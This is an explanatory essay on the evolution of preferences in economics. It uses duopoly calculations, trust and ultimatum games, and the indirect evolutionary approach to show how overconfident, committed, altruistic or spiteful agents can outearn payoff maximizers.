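# When biased or committed agents outcompete payoff maximizers

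## Why would anyone expect competition to favour maximizers, and what could go wrong with that argument?

Economic models usually describe firms, traders and consumers as maximizers, agents who judge their situation correctly and choose whatever brings them the most. Real people often do neither. *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2005) lists studies of overconfident judges, physicians, engineers and entrepreneurs, along with experiments in which subjects give up money to reward or punish someone else. The traditional reply is that agents who pass up profit lose ground to competitors who don't, so those that survive behave like maximizers, whatever their beliefs or motives.

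Since the 1980s, research on the evolution of preferences has shown that this reply can fail when rivals react to what an agent is like. If rivals know that an agent is stubborn, spiteful or overconfident, they may give way to it, and it may then earn more than a maximizer would in its place. Economists in this field use "material payoff" or "fitness" to mean what selection rewards (profit for a firm, offspring for an animal), regardless of what the agent wants. A "disposition" or "type" is a stable feature of an agent's preferences or beliefs that can make it act differently from a maximizer.

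### The argument from selection

The best-known version of this argument comes from Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. An expert billiard player does not solve equations before a shot, but we can predict his shots well by supposing that he does, because he would not be an expert if he couldn't reach roughly the same result. Friedman thought the same of businessmen, whose decisions may come from habit or chance. If those decisions happen to match the ones that maximize expected returns, the firm prospers and acquires the means to expand. Otherwise it loses resources and survives only as long as someone supplies more from outside. Friedman concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximized.

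Economists usually cite Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) for the claim that competition favours maximizers, but his own claim was weaker. He took "realized positive profits" as the mark of success and denied that survival requires maximum profits. A firm has to do better than its actual competitors, not better than a hypothetical perfect one, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. He illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the gasoline were moved to another road, different travellers would advance, even though nobody had changed course.

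The example can support either side of the argument, which may be why evolutionary economists and defenders of the maximization principle both claim the article, as Levallois (2009) points out in *One analogy can hide another*. Selection can produce behaviour that looks sensible even though nobody reasoned their way to it, but it can only select among the roads that somebody took. Manne and Zywicki (2014) stress in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* that Alchian thought firms could not actually operate as rational maximizers.

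Competition alone does not support the strong conclusion that non-maximizers disappear. Some firms must maximize profit, or come close to it. Firms must keep their habits, and conditions must stay stable, for long enough that differences in profit add up. Profit must determine growth, with no patron covering losses. Competitive pressure must also be strong enough to eliminate firms that slack off. Alchian raised most of these doubts himself.

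The argument also makes a less obvious assumption, that everything else, including what rivals do, is the same for a maximizing firm and a non-maximizing one. In that case the maximizer does at least as well, since it picks the best action available. But if rivals treat the two firms differently, the non-maximizer may earn more because it faces a better situation, even though the maximizer still makes the best of its own.

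A wheat farmer among thousands can hardly gain from a biased or committed temperament, because no neighbour changes his planting in response to it. In their survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) use the term "decision problems" for such cases, where each agent's material payoff depends only on its own act. In decision problems, a population of material payoff maximizers resists invasion by any disposition that leads to different behaviour. They find a similar result when agents do affect one another but types are private, the population is very large, and agents are matched at random. But when agents know each other's types, some other disposition can invade a population of maximizers in virtually all games.

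Friedman thought an economist could treat cigarette makers as perfect competitors when predicting the effect of a tax on retail prices, but not when predicting their response to wartime price controls, because each firm then cared about its market share. He wished for a more general theory that would also cover cases where "fewness of numbers" makes a difference, which are the cases where the selection argument is weakest.

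### What "maximizer" can mean

Much confusion about these results comes from failing to distinguish between maximizing material payoff, maximizing some utility function, and having accurate beliefs. An agent can easily do one of these without doing all three.

A winemaker who cares about prestige may knowingly spend more on barrels than the extra sales will return. Her beliefs are accurate, and her choices may be consistent, maximizing a utility function that includes prestige, but she does not maximize profit. An entrepreneur who cares only about money, and who believes his product will sell twice as well as it will, is also consistent. He is an expected-utility maximizer, meaning that his choices yield the highest average utility weighted by the probabilities he believes, but those probabilities are wrong. A shopkeeper may know her customers well and still price by a conventional markup,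 maximizing nothing in particular. If the markup happens to be right, she will earn as much as anyone could.

In the strict sense used in the selection argument, a maximizer (or realist) has correct beliefs and chooses the act with the highest expected material payoff, given what others do. Alchian held that under uncertainty each act has a distribution of possible profits, and that it is nonsense to ask whether a higher average with a wide spread is "the maximum" compared with a lower average and a narrow spread. Ranking acts by their average payoff, as this definition does, is a useful convention, but a cautious person who prefers the narrow spread is making no mistake.

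In the notation of Heifetz and colleagues, each player acts on a perceived payoff, which is the actual material payoff plus an extra term for the player's disposition. A player of type zero has no extra term. The term can represent a false belief about the return to effort or a taste for harming the other player, and an outside observer may be unable to tell which. Utility maximizers can still win when profit maximizers lose, since the winners may be maximizing something other than profit.

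### Best response, equilibrium and selection

An agent's best response is the act that best satisfies its own preferences, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of acts in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so nobody would gain by changing only their own act. The players might still all prefer another combination that none of them can bring about alone.

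In most of these models, behaviour settles quickly while the mix of dispositions in the population changes slowly. The usual assumption is that this slow change follows payoff-monotonic selection, which Heifetz and colleagues define to mean that one type's share of the population grows faster than another's exactly when its average material payoff is higher. This might happen because successful agents have more children, because others copy them, or because they take part in a larger share of all transactions. Payoff-monotonic selection is a stricter test than Alchian's. A firm that makes a steady profit passes Alchian's test, but under payoff-monotonic selection its type's share still falls relative to that of any type that earns more.

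### Why binding oneself can pay

The economist Thomas Schelling supplied the idea that defeats the argument, some decades before anyone applied it to evolution. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled much later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

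His example is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but just saying he won't pay more would convince nobody. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. At $16,000 he gains $4,000. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale can do no better than accept. The buyer gains by making his own options worse because the seller adjusts to them.

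Schelling noted that the bet helps the buyer only if the seller sees and understands it; otherwise it is a "needless surrender of flexibility". It must also be hard to undo, because the seller might otherwise pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The seller can make a commitment too, and if he has meanwhile bound himself to $19,000, there is no sale and both lose.

A negotiator can be committed by character as well as by contract. Schelling remarked that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. Someone who really will not budge needs no bet to bind him, provided that the other side knows this. When obstinacy is a trait and not just a bargaining tactic, selection could favour it.

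### A duopoly in numbers

Two firms selling the same good make the point exact. Let firm 1 produce q₁ and firm 2 produce q₂, and let the margin on each unit (price minus unit cost) be 120 − q₁ − q₂. Khan (2008), in *Suggested Solutions to Assignment 3*, works through this case with a price of 130 minus total output and a cost of 10. Firm 1's profit is

q₁ × (120 − q₁ − q₂).

An extra unit earns the margin but also lowers the margin on every unit firm 1 already sells. The two effects balance when 120 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0, which gives the best response

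q₁ = (120 − q₂) / 2.

Firm 2's best response has the same form, q₂ = (120 − q₁) / 2. If the firms choose at the same time (Cournot competition), equilibrium requires both equations to hold. By symmetry q = (120 − q) / 2, so 3q = 120 and q = 40. The margin is 120 − 80 = 40, and each firm earns 40 × 40 = 1,600. Firms that start elsewhere and keep responding to each other's last output also converge to 40. For example, if one firm produces 50, the other responds with 35, the first then produces 42.5, and the second 38.75. Both firms would earn more, 1,800 each, if they each produced 30, but a firm that expects its rival to produce 30 can earn even more by producing more than 30 itself.

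Now let firm 1 choose first, where firm 2 can see it, with no way of going back. This is Stackelberg competition. Firm 1 knows that firm 2 will answer with (120 − q₁) / 2, so the margin will be

120 − q₁ − (120 − q₁) / 2 = 60 − q₁ / 2,

and firm 1's profit will be 60q₁ − q₁² / 2. That is highest where 60 − q₁ = 0, at q₁ = 60. Firm 2 answers with 30. The margin is 30, so the leader earns 60 × 30 = 1,800 and the follower 30 × 30 = 900. As Montagnana, in *Oligopoly Notes*, shows for the general case, the leader can't end up below its Cournot profit, since it could always choose the Cournot quantity and the follower would match it.

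| Case | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Margin | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Firm 1 produces 60, firm 2 does not know | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Firm 1 visibly moves first | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Firm 1 could still revise after seeing 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,350 |
| Both have bound themselves to 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

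If firm 1 produces 60 and firm 2 stays at 40, firm 1's profit falls by 400. When firm 2 cuts its output from 40 to 30, the margin rises by 10 on 60 units, which adds 600. Firm 1's net gain of 200 therefore comes entirely from firm 2's cut. Firm 1's best response to 30 is 45, so it would like to cut back once firm 2 has settled on 30. But if firm 2 expected that, it would not have settled on 30. The bottom row is Schelling's stalemate.

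Firm 2 retreats because the two outputs are strategic substitutes, meaning that more from one side makes the other want to do less. Actions are strategic complements when more from one side makes the other want to do more. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) distinguishes the two by whether aggressive play by one firm lowers or raises its competitors' marginal profit. In the duopoly, each extra unit from firm 1 lowers firm 2's marginal profit by one, so the outputs are substitutes. When firms compete on price and demand is linear, their prices are complements, so a price cut by one firm makes the other want to cut its price too. In general, though, either quantity or price competition can produce either relation.

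### Two ways for a non-maximizer to earn more

Gains like the leader's in the duopoly come from how rivals react, so the leader does not have to move first. It can gain as long as firm 2 expects firm 1 to choose 60 and cannot persuade it to choose otherwise. A manager who overestimates demand might have a similar effect.

A bold agent can also gain when nobody reacts to its boldness. Suppose an investment of 100 returns either 300 or nothing, with equal chances, for an average profit of 50. A cautious investor may reasonably decline it, while an overconfident one, who puts the chance of success at 80 percent, takes it and does better on average. Some accounts use gains like these to explain why overconfident traders succeed. The cautious investor is still maximizing expected utility, but is risk-averse. A maximizer in the strict sense, who cares only about expected material payoff, would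 also have taken the investment, and nobody can beat him on average this way.

Alchian expected that the more uncertain the world, the more often profits would go to the "venturesome and lucky" instead of the careful. He borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair stops once the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. At a toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. So a long run of success is poor evidence of skill unless we know how many people started, and a list of the richest survivors may be full of bold people even where boldness loses money on average.

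The two mechanisms differ in whether they depend on others knowing the agent's disposition. A firm that produces 60 without its rival's knowledge earns 1,200 when it could have earned 1,600, but the overconfident investor earns the same 50 on average whether or not anyone knows he is overconfident.

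## How can a biased agent earn more than a maximizer?

In 1987 the economist Robert Frank argued that a purely self-interested person, free to choose his own utility function, might want one with a conscience. A conscience rules out profitable cheating, but if other people can recognize it, they may offer its owner deals that they would never offer a cheat. Noeske (2011), in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs*, describes Frank as arguing that recognizable emotions can benefit the person who has them by changing what others do.

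*From Teleology to Evolution*, by Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, models this with a small game. Ann decides whether to trust Bob. If she doesn't, she gets s and he gets nothing. If she does, Bob can reward her, so that she gets 1 and he gets r, or exploit her, so that she gets nothing and he gets 1. Both s and r are between 0 and 1. If Bob has a conscience, exploiting Ann reduces his satisfaction by m but doesn't change his material payoff, so he rewards her if m is greater than 1 − r.

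Suppose that s is 0.5, r is 0.6, and Ann can see Bob's m. If m is 0.5, she trusts him and he earns 0.6. If m is 0, she keeps her 0.5 and he earns nothing. Without a conscience, Bob makes no mistake at any point and would earn 1 if Ann trusted him, but she doesn't, because she can see that his m is 0.

### The indirect evolutionary approach

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned this kind of reasoning into a general method in 1992. According to Alger and Weibull, the name "indirect evolutionary approach" came six years later, from Güth and Kliemt. The method has four steps:

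1. Each agent has a disposition that it got from its parents, its upbringing or imitation.
2. Agents meet, and each chooses the act it likes best given what the other does. The modeller solves for the equilibrium.
3. The modeller works out what each agent earns in material terms, leaving out the feelings or false beliefs behind the choice. In the trust game, this means setting m back to zero once we know what Bob does.
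4. Dispositions that earn more on average become more common, and the process repeats with the new mix.

In the older, direct approach, agents inherit the act itself. Alger and Weibull point out that a stable population then behaves just like a population of maximizers, because an act can be stable only if it is a best response to itself in material terms. In the duopoly of the previous section, a firm born to produce 60 would meet rivals born to produce 40. It would earn 1,200 against them, while they would earn 1,600 against one another, so firms of its type would die out. The indirect approach gives a different answer because agents inherit only their motives and beliefs, and can adjust their acts to whoever they face.

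### Güth and Yaari's bargainers

Güth and Yaari used the method to ask whether a tendency to reject unfair offers could survive in ultimatum bargaining. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can only accept or reject. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. We can reconstruct Güth and Yaari's argument with the simplified game that *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) uses for a related purpose.

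The proposer divides a sum of 2 and can either offer an equal split or keep 2 − ε and offer only ε. An "egoist" cares only about how much he gets, so as a responder he accepts either offer. A "revengeful" player gets more satisfaction from rejecting a greedy offer than from receiving ε, so he accepts only the equal split. When proposing, both types want as much as they can get. Güth and Yaari crucially assumed that players recognize each other's type.

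Let ε be 0.2, and let everyone play each role once. A proposer who faces an egoist offers 0.2 and keeps 1.8. A proposer who faces a revengeful player offers 1, since a greedy offer would leave the proposer with nothing. In a population of egoists, everyone earns 1.8 + 0.2 = 2. A single revengeful newcomer earns 1.8 + 1 = 2.8. As the revengeful type spreads, proposers earn less, but this affects both types equally because they meet the same mix of responders. The revengeful type therefore stays 0.8 ahead at every mix. When everyone is revengeful, each player earns 2 again, and a lone egoist would earn only 1.2. The revengeful disposition is therefore evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of egoists can't invade.

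A revengeful player never actually rejects an offer, because proposers know he would reject a greedy one and so never make it. His willingness to give up 0.2 therefore never lowers his payoff. If proposers couldn't tell the types apart, a lone revengeful player among egoists would get only greedy offers, reject them, and earn 1.8 instead of 2.

The population gains nothing from the change, since players divide the same sum before and after. In the trust game, by contrast, a visible conscience leaves both players better off than distrust would. Selection in these models depends only on how well one type does relative to another, so a disposition can spread whether the group's total payoff rises, falls or stays the same.

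### The types game

Rejecting offers and feeling guilty are specific dispositions in specific games. Heifetz and colleagues put the idea in a general form, using the perceived payoff introduced in the previous section. If player i chooses xᵢ and player j chooses xⱼ, player i's perceived payoff is

U(xᵢ, xⱼ, τᵢ) = Π(xᵢ, xⱼ) + B(xᵢ, xⱼ, τᵢ).

Here Π is the material payoff and B is the extra term for a player of type τᵢ. Any utility function can be written as this sum, because B can be defined as the difference between that utility and the material payoff.

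They assume that each pair of types has exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies (that is, without randomizing), with acts x̂ᵢ and x̂ⱼ that depend on both types. Putting these acts into the material payoff gives the fitness of type τᵢ when it meets type τⱼ:

f(τᵢ, τⱼ) = Π(x̂ᵢ(τᵢ, τⱼ), x̂ⱼ(τᵢ, τⱼ)).

This function defines the types game, in which the "moves" are dispositions and the payoffs are what they earn in equilibrium. Nobody chooses a disposition, but we can analyze the game as if they did. A type is strictly dominated if some other type earns more against every possible opponent. Under payoff-monotonic selection, a dominated type's share shrinks towards zero. Once it has nearly vanished, a type that did well only against it may become dominated too, and so on. Heifetz and colleagues prove that if only one type survives this repeated elimination, the population converges to it, provided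 that every type in the range was present at the start and growth rates satisfy some technical conditions. This result goes further than evolutionary stability, which guarantees only that a population stays put once it has arrived.

### An optimistic duopolist

In the duopoly, the true margin on each unit is 120 − q₁ − q₂. Suppose firm 1 believes it is 150 − q₁ − q₂. Heifetz and colleagues call such a firm an optimist. It is overconfident about what its output will earn, though not necessarily about its information or its rank. Its best response is (150 − q₂) / 2, while that of firm 2, the realist, is still (120 − q₁) / 2. In equilibrium, q₁ = 60 and q₂ = 30. The true margin is then 30, so the optimist earns 1,800 and the realist 900.

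This is the Stackelberg outcome, even though neither firm moved first. A realist in firm 1's place would want to cut output to 45 units, but the optimist expects a margin of 60 and a profit of 3,600, and given that belief, 60 units is the best amount to produce. Its mistake commits it to that output, much as the bet in Schelling's house sale works as a commitment.

The realist doesn't need to know the optimist's beliefs if it can observe the optimist's output. If both start at 40, the optimist moves to 55 and the realist responds with 32.5. The optimist then moves to 58.75, and the realist to about 30.6. Heifetz and colleagues use this kind of convergence to justify assuming equilibrium play even if the players don't know each other's types at first.

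The assumption that the optimist never learns is harder to believe. Its margin is always half of what it expected, yet in the model it never revises its estimate. But the result doesn't depend on a false belief. A firm that knows the true demand but likes being big, and so values each unit sold at 30 on top of the profit, would produce the same quantities and have no error to correct. An owner might get the same behaviour from a manager by paying him for sales.

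### Why a small bias is nearly free

We can see where the gain comes from by comparing what the optimist earns with what it would have earned if its realist rival had stayed at 40.

| Overestimate of demand | Optimist's output | Realist's output | Optimist's profit if the realist stayed at 40 | Gain from the realist's cut | Optimist's actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
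| 3 | 42 | 39 | 1,596 | 42 | 1,638 |
| 15 | 50 | 35 | 1,500 | 250 | 1,750 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 |
| 60 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 75 | 90 | 15 | −900 | 2,250 | 1,350 |

With an overestimate of 3, the firm loses 4 by producing too much but gains 42 because its rival produces less. With an overestimate of 30, it loses 400 and gains 600. The loss grows with the square of the overestimate, while the gain at first grows roughly in proportion to it. A small overestimate therefore raises the firm's profit, but with one above 60 the firm earns less than it would with an accurate estimate.

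The same thing happens in the general model. If type τᵢ changes slightly, its fitness changes by

∂f/∂τᵢ = (∂Π/∂xᵢ)(∂x̂ᵢ/∂τᵢ) + (∂Π/∂xⱼ)(∂x̂ⱼ/∂τᵢ).

Heifetz and colleagues call these the direct and indirect effects of the disposition. The direct effect comes from the agent's own change of behaviour. A maximizer is already at the top of its payoff curve, where the slope ∂Π/∂xᵢ is zero, so a small step in either direction reduces its payoff very little.

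There is no reason to expect the indirect effect to be zero. It is the effect of the rival's action on the agent's payoff, multiplied by the effect of the agent's type on the rival's action. In the duopoly, an extra unit from the rival lowers the firm's profit, and the rival produces less when the firm is more optimistic. Both factors are negative, so their product is positive and optimism raises the firm's profit. In other games the product may be negative, and then a small bias in the opposite direction raises the agent's payoff.

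The direct effect of departing from maximizing can never be positive, so the overconfident investor in the previous section could beat a cautious investor but not a maximizer.

### When both firms are optimists

An optimist does well against a realist, but if optimism spreads, optimists will increasingly meet one another. Suppose that every firm is either a realist or overestimates demand by 24, and that they meet in pairs. The types game then has these payoffs:

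| Pair | Output of each | Margin | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two realists | 40 and 40 | 40 | 1,600 and 1,600 |
| Realist and optimist | 32 and 56 | 32 | 1,024 and 1,792 |
| Two optimists | 48 and 48 | 24 | 1,152 and 1,152 |

Against a realist, an optimist earns 1,792 and a realist earns 1,600. Against an optimist, an optimist earns 1,152 and a realist earns 1,024. Optimist is therefore the dominant type. If p is the share of optimists in the population, optimists' average profit exceeds realists' by 192 − 64p, which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. Optimists take over from any starting mix that includes some of them. Average profit is then 1,152, compared with 1,600 in a population of realists.

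Their beliefs put the firms in a prisoner's dilemma. They would all earn more if they were all realists, but a single realist in a population of optimists would earn less than if it were also an optimist. Part of the profit the firms lose goes to their customers, who get 96 units instead of 80 at a lower price.

### How much optimism survives

If every degree of bias can compete, 24 is also where the population ends up. To see why, let the true margin be α − q₁ − bq₂. Here α is the strength of demand, 120 so far, and b measures how much the other firm's output hurts. If b is 1 the products are identical, and if b is 0 they have nothing to do with each other. Firm 1 overestimates α by τ₁, so it chooses q₁ to satisfy

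α + τ₁ − 2q₁ − bq₂ = 0.

Rearranging this, the true margin α − q₁ − bq₂ equals q₁ − τ₁, and firm 1's true profit is q₁(q₁ − τ₁). Solving the condition together with its counterpart for firm 2 gives

q₁ = [2(α + τ₁) − b(α + τ₂)] / (4 − b²),

so each unit of extra bias raises firm 1's output by 2 / (4 − b²). Differentiating the profit with respect to τ₁, the best bias satisfies

[2 / (4 − b²)] × (2q₁ − τ₁) − q₁ = 0,

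which simplifies to τ₁ = b²q₁ / 2. With identical products, the most profitable overestimate is half the firm's own output, which is why 30 was best for a firm that produced 60 against a realist. If both firms have the same bias τ, each produces (α + τ) / (2 + b). Substituting this for q₁ gives the limiting bias:

τ = b²α / (4 + 2b − b²).

With α = 120 and b = 1, this is 120 / 5 = 24. Heifetz and colleagues state the result for b strictly between −1 and 1, so identical products (b = 1) are the limiting case, but the calculation still works. Because b is squared in the numerator, optimism is also an advantage when b is negative, meaning that each side's output helps the other.

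With identical products, the best bias against a rival with bias τ₂ is 30 − τ₂ / 4. If biases in the population range from 0 to 120, the best responses lie between 0 and 30, so every type above 30 is dominated and dies out. Against the remaining types, the best responses lie between 22.5 and 30, so types below 22.5 die out next. The following round leaves 22.5 to about 24.4, and further rounds converge to 24.

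The result depends on which types are present at the start, and it is harder to show what replaces maximizers than to show that they can be invaded. Consider a population of only realists and extreme optimists, which are firms that overestimate demand by 54. An extreme optimist earns 1,672 against a realist, so it can invade. But against another extreme optimist it earns only 232, while a realist would earn 484. The population settles at about two extreme optimists in every nine firms. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) gives a similar example with spiteful fishermen. A lone spiteful fisherman earns about 16.02 among maximizers who earn 16, but once everyone is spiteful, a maximizer would earn more than they do.

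### Almost every game

The flat-top argument doesn't depend on prices or quantities, so it should apply widely. In *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007), Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel proved that it does. In nearly any game, and for nearly any way of distorting what a player wants, the player will earn more with some amount of that distortion than with none. No payoff-monotonic process will then eliminate the distortion, and the population will not converge to payoff-maximizing behaviour. They add that maximizers need not prevail even if others observe preferences only imperfectly.

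Under Alger's conditions, acts must be numbers that can vary continuously, with room to move both up and down from any of them. The payoff function and the distortion must both be three times differentiable. A factory already running at full capacity doesn't meet these conditions, because its manager can't respond to optimism by producing more.

Games with only a few possible actions are another exception, because a small bias may not change what an agent does. *Indirect Evolutionary Approach* (Oechssler 2018) describes a version of the duopoly with just three output levels, in which two maximizers earn 4 each. A firm whose taste for the highest output is worth less than 1 to it would behave exactly like a maximizer. The newcomer in Oechssler's example has a taste strong enough that it chooses the highest output whatever its rival does. A rival who knows this produces less, and the newcomer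 earns 5.

"Almost every" also refers to the set of all possible smooth games, so the theorem doesn't establish how many real markets are affected or how strongly. The exceptions are games in which the indirect effect is exactly zero, for example because rivals don't respond at all, and a tiny change to the payoffs can turn such a game into one where some bias raises an agent's payoff. But that bias may then be tiny as well. In the duopoly with b = 0.1, where the two products hardly compete, the limiting bias is about 0.29 on a demand of 120. A firm with the best possible bias earns about 0.02 more than a realist would against a realist rival, on a profit of 3,265. Selection would need an extremely long time to act on such a difference, and ordinary luck would affect profits far more. Under the theorem, maximizers aren't safe in such a market, but an economist who assumed that the firms maximize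 profit would make no noticeable error.

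## Which dispositions win in which kinds of interaction?

In almost every game some bias raises an agent's payoff, but the theorem doesn't specify which one. Optimism helped the duopolist, but generosity or restraint can help in other games, so the advantage of commitment doesn't imply that aggression is favoured. Heifetz and colleagues derived a rule for finding the direction of the favoured bias from two facts about the game and one about the trait.

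### The sign rule

The rule splits the indirect effect of a small bias, the one that works through the rival's reaction, into three factors:

sign of τ̂ = sign of (∂Π/∂xⱼ) × (∂²Π/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) × (∂²B/∂xᵢ∂τᵢ).

Here τ̂ is the type the population converges to, and the derivatives describe an interaction between two maximizers. The first factor is positive if the rival's action helps the agent and negative if it hurts. The second is positive for strategic complements and negative for substitutes. The third is positive if a higher type makes the agent want to do more. If any factor is zero, maximizers survive. The proof requires that fitness has a single peak in the agent's own type, and that the best type shifts less than one for one with the opponent's type.

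Take a trait that makes its owner do more, so that the third factor is positive. Four cases remain.

*Each player's action hurts the other player, and the actions are substitutes.* Suppose two fishermen share a lake. If one is known to fish hard, he leaves less for the other, who then goes out less often. This benefits the first fisherman, just as optimism benefited the duopolist.

*The rival's action helps, and actions are complements.* Two partners write a book, and each works better when the other works hard. An enthusiast draws more effort out of his partner, so he benefits from the trait here too. The same is true of prices when they are complements.

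*The rival's action hurts, and actions are complements.* Two parties sit at neighbouring tables in a restaurant, and each raises its voice to be heard over the other. A party known to be loud makes its neighbours louder, so being soft-spoken is an advantage. Soft-spoken diners talk a little more quietly than would suit them best, but their neighbours also quieten down.

*The rival's action helps, and actions are substitutes.* When two flatmates share a kitchen, the more one cleans, the less the other needs to, so the flatmate who hardly notices dirt gets a clean kitchen while the other does most of the cleaning.

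A disposition to do less wins in the last two cases, but only the diners' restraint is considerate.

The third factor matters because similar beliefs can change behaviour in opposite ways. A co-author who overrates what his effort will achieve works harder, while one who thinks he is too talented to need effort works less. Both are overconfident, but only the first would lead his partner to work harder too.

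### Altruism and spite

Suppose an agent maximizes its own material payoff plus τ times the other's. It is altruistic if τ is positive and spiteful if τ is negative. An altruist does more of whatever helps the other and less of whatever hurts, so the third factor has the same sign as the first, at least in a symmetric game. Their product is then positive, so only the second factor matters. Selection favours altruism when actions are complements and spite when they are substitutes. This fits the diners, whose restraint is a form of altruism, and the idle flatmate, who behaves as a spiteful agent would.

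Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, concluded that the winning disposition depends on whether actions are complements or substitutes. They used the linear game from the previous section, in which agent i earns (α − xᵢ − bxⱼ)xᵢ. Actions are substitutes if b is positive and complements if it is negative.

We can find the stable weight by asking what a maximizer leaves out of account. An agent with weight τⱼ responds to xᵢ with

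xⱼ = [α − b(1 + τⱼ)xᵢ] / 2,

so an extra unit from agent i changes xⱼ by −b(1 + τⱼ) / 2. Each unit of xⱼ costs agent i bxᵢ, so the response is worth b²(1 + τⱼ)xᵢ / 2 to it. A maximizer, who takes xⱼ as given, ignores this amount. An agent with weight τᵢ ignores it too, but adds a term of its own, −τᵢbxⱼ, for the effect on the other's payoff. The best weight makes the two equal:

−τᵢbxⱼ = b²(1 + τⱼ)xᵢ / 2.

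When both agents have the same weight and choose the same action, this reduces to −τ = b(1 + τ) / 2, so

τ = −b / (2 + b).

With α = 120, the results are as follows:

| | Agents harm each other (b = 0.4) | Agents help each other (b = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable weight on the other's payoff | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Action of each of two maximizers | 50 | 75 |
| Action of each of two stable types | 51.4 | 80 |
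| Material payoff of each of two maximizers | 2,500 | 5,625 |
| Material payoff of each of two stable types | 2,469 | 5,760 |

Spite leaves everyone slightly worse off than they would be in a population of maximizers, while altruism leaves everyone better off, though still with less than the 6,000 each that two agents would earn if they helped each other as much as would be best for both.

Bester and Güth allowed only weights between 0 and 1, with b between −1 and 1. They found the altruistic solution for negative b, but for positive b the stable weight was zero because they had excluded spite. Bolle's *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?* (2000) allowed negative weights, and the formula −b / (2 + b) then gave the stable weight for both negative and positive b. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* extended the result to a wider range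 of b, including values above 2. These results all concerned stability. Heifetz and colleagues proved that the population converges to the stable weight from any starting mix that includes every weight from −1 to 1, but their proof covers only b strictly between −0.5 and 0.4, excluding zero.

Possajennikov also pointed out that evolved preferences partly determine whether actions are substitutes or complements. In the formula for xⱼ above, the response to xᵢ shrinks as τⱼ falls. At τⱼ = −1, the rival cares only about the difference between the two payoffs and doesn't respond to xᵢ at all, so the best weight against him is zero.

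*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a later paper on the same model, describes these results as altruism evolving where actions benefit the other side and spite evolving where they harm it. This description is equivalent in the linear game, but it would give the wrong answer for both the diners and the flatmates.

### Wanting to come out ahead

People often care about how they do compared with others, and firms may pay managers for beating the industry average. In *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997) studied symmetric games in which some players care only about their own payoff and others also care about its ratio to the average. They found that the players who care about relative payoff earn more than the payoff maximizers in broad classes of games, including standard models of competition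 in quantities and in prices.

Their argument for two players and complements is by contradiction. Suppose that Max, a maximizer, earned more than Rita, who also wants to do well relative to him. Rita could draw level by copying his action, and they show that with complements this would also raise her own payoff. She would therefore have done it already, so Max can't be ahead in equilibrium. The argument for substitutes needs further conditions, such as that the game between maximizers has no lopsided equilibrium.

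Under complements, Rita can earn more than Max while earning less than she would if both were maximizers, so her advantage over him is consistent with the sign rule, which favours altruism there. In the linear game with b = −0.4, suppose Rita cares only about the difference between her payoff and Max's. She chooses 60 and earns 5,328, while he chooses 72 and earns 5,184. Two maximizers would have earned 5,625 each, so her disposition lowers her own payoff by 297 and his by 441.

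Whether her type spreads depends on whom she competes with. If she and Max are the whole population, her type does better. In a large population that meets in random pairs, almost every maximizer meets another maximizer and earns 5,625, which is more than she does, so her type dies out. Koçkesen and colleagues assume a small population in which everyone plays against everyone, and they note that even altruism can survive under random matching. When actions are substitutes, a moderate concern for relative success can do well in both settings. With b = 0.4, a player who puts a weight of about −0.21 on a maximizer's payoff earns 2,504, while the maximizer earns 2,457. Two maximizers who meet earn 2,500 each.

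A player who wants to finish ahead can still finish behind. Koçkesen and colleagues give the example of a "hawk-dove" game in which two players earn 10 each if both yield and 1 each if both fight. If only one fights, the fighter earns 15 and the other gets 5. If Max is going to fight, Rita can fight too and tie with him at 1, or yield and get 5. Unless she cares a great deal about equality, she yields, and Max finishes 10 ahead. Her envy doesn't commit her to fighting, and the game has a lopsided equilibrium that favours whichever player the other expects to fight. Hehenkamp (2006), in *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games*, showed that the advantage of envy also extends to some games with neither complements nor substitutes, and applied his criteria to contests in which two players spend resources to win a prize.

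### Toughness in bargaining

Bargainers often overrate the strength of their own case. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, found that such a bias can survive when people meet at random and bargain with private information, because the opponent sees how tough the bargainer is and adjusts. For an important class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

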